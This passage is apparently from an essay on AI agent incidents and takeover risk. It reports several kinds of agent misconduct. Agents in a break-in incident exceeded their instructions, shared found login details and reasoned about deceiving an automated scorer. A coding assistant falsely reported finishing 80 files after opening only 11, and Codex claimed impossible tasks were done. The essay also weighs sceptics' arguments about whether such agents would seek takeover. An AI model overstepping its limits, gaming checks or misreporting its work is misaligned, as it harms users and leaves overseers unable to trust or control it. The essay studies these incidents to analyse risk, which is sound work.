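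Limiting each agent's working time did not keep the project short. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. A succession of short-lived agents might therefore meet Carlsmith's condition about caring over a long enough period, even if no single agent did.

There is no record of any of the agents trying to take over the world, but this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because the agents could not have succeeded. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

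### How often agents overstep

The Hugging Face attack became famous because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents exceed their instructions. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests, or about 8% of runs. If the 19 actions had been spread randomly across the runs, we would expect about 18 runs to contain at least one. Only 10 did, which suggests that some tasks made overstepping more likely, or that an agent that had overstepped once was more likely to do it again.

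The Institute's figure comes from tests that ask agents to break into things, so we can't apply it to an assistant that books flights. OpenAI's exam was also unusual, because the company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and left out the instructions that tell its commercial products to stay within bounds. In a test it created afterwards, OpenAI found that restoring the normal instructions and tools could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own preliminary result, but it agrees with Hoscilowicz's finding that a few sentences in a prompt can greatly change how often models propose such actions.

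Making agents a hundred times less likely to overstep might not be enough when a company runs thousands of them. If 1,000 out of 20,000 would have overstepped before, ten still would. A single agent found the Hugging Face login details and shared them with the rest. When agents can share what they find, many more may join an attack than would have started one alone.

### Assistants that stop early

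Many customers instead complain that their AI agents do too little. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts Stuart Russell's story of a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Code to go through 80 files and fix what it could. It produced a full report saying it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chip company AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. She concluded that the tool had become "lazy" because it stopped reasoning early and chose the easiest action over the best one.

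Anthropic blamed several programming problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise that accidentally made it do less. Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who grade models' answers tend to prefer long ones, which look thorough. Long answers cost more, so developers then train models to be brief, and if they overdo it, the models start skipping work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also pointed to the pressure to save computing power. OpenAI has acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have finished tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible.

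Apart from Laurenzo's audit, these are complaints and anecdotes, and users are more likely to report a skipped file than a job done properly. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that every capable agent pursues its assigned goal as far as it can, because an agent trying to fix as many files as possible would have opened the other 69.

### Too lazy to take over?

Some sceptics of AI takeover argue that training will tend to produce systems that are deceitful, flattering and lazy, without anyone intending it. Models learn from what people write, and people lie to avoid work far more often than they lie to gain power. Training then rewards whatever looks good to the person or program doing the grading. If two models look equally good and one costs half as much to run, the company will keep the cheaper one, even if it cuts corners.

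On this argument, ambition wastes effort. An agent that plans how to dominate the game of Go in ten thousand years will lose to one that concentrates on the current game. Conquering the world is extremely difficult and usually ends badly for those who try, so an agent that can get its reward by faking a report has no reason to attempt it. A system that has survived by pleasing people might also dislike any plan that would anger all of them. The sceptics still think such systems could do harm. If governments put the systems in charge of an economy, the systems might make everything worse while every official figure improved.

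The Hugging Face attack supports part of this. The agents tried to fake success but showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone. Nolan treats the break-in as a more extreme version of the corner-cutting that customers complain about.

But the agents were persistent. A lazy agent would have given up on an impossible task or submitted the flag it had calculated. OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on any task, and that they were more likely to use the message board the longer it let them work. Developers can train models to save effort or to persist, and they have commercial reasons to do both, since they may want cheap answers to simple questions as well as agents that finish week-long projects.

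The attack also raises a problem for the sceptics' expectation that models will eventually have to do the real work as developers close off shortcuts. In ExploitGym, the real work was often impossible and the agents believed the checking was strict. They cheated in a much more elaborate way than the coding assistant that skipped 69 files. That assistant faced no strict check, so it needed only a false report.

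A wish to please people didn't restrain the agents much either. METR found that they reasoned constantly about deceiving the automated scorer and very rarely about hiding from humans. They seem to have given little thought to how people would react. That is understandable if automated scores determined most of their rewards, but it means we can't count on a fear of angering eight billion people to restrain a superintelligence.

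The sceptics' claim about scope is harder to dismiss. Training may well favour agents that concentrate on the task at hand over agents with very long-term plans, and nothing in these incidents contradicts that. But an agent can take drastic actions to complete its current task, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Taking over the world would have been far too difficult a way for these agents to pass an exam. If a superintelligence could do it easily, the difficulty would no longer be much of a reason to refrain.
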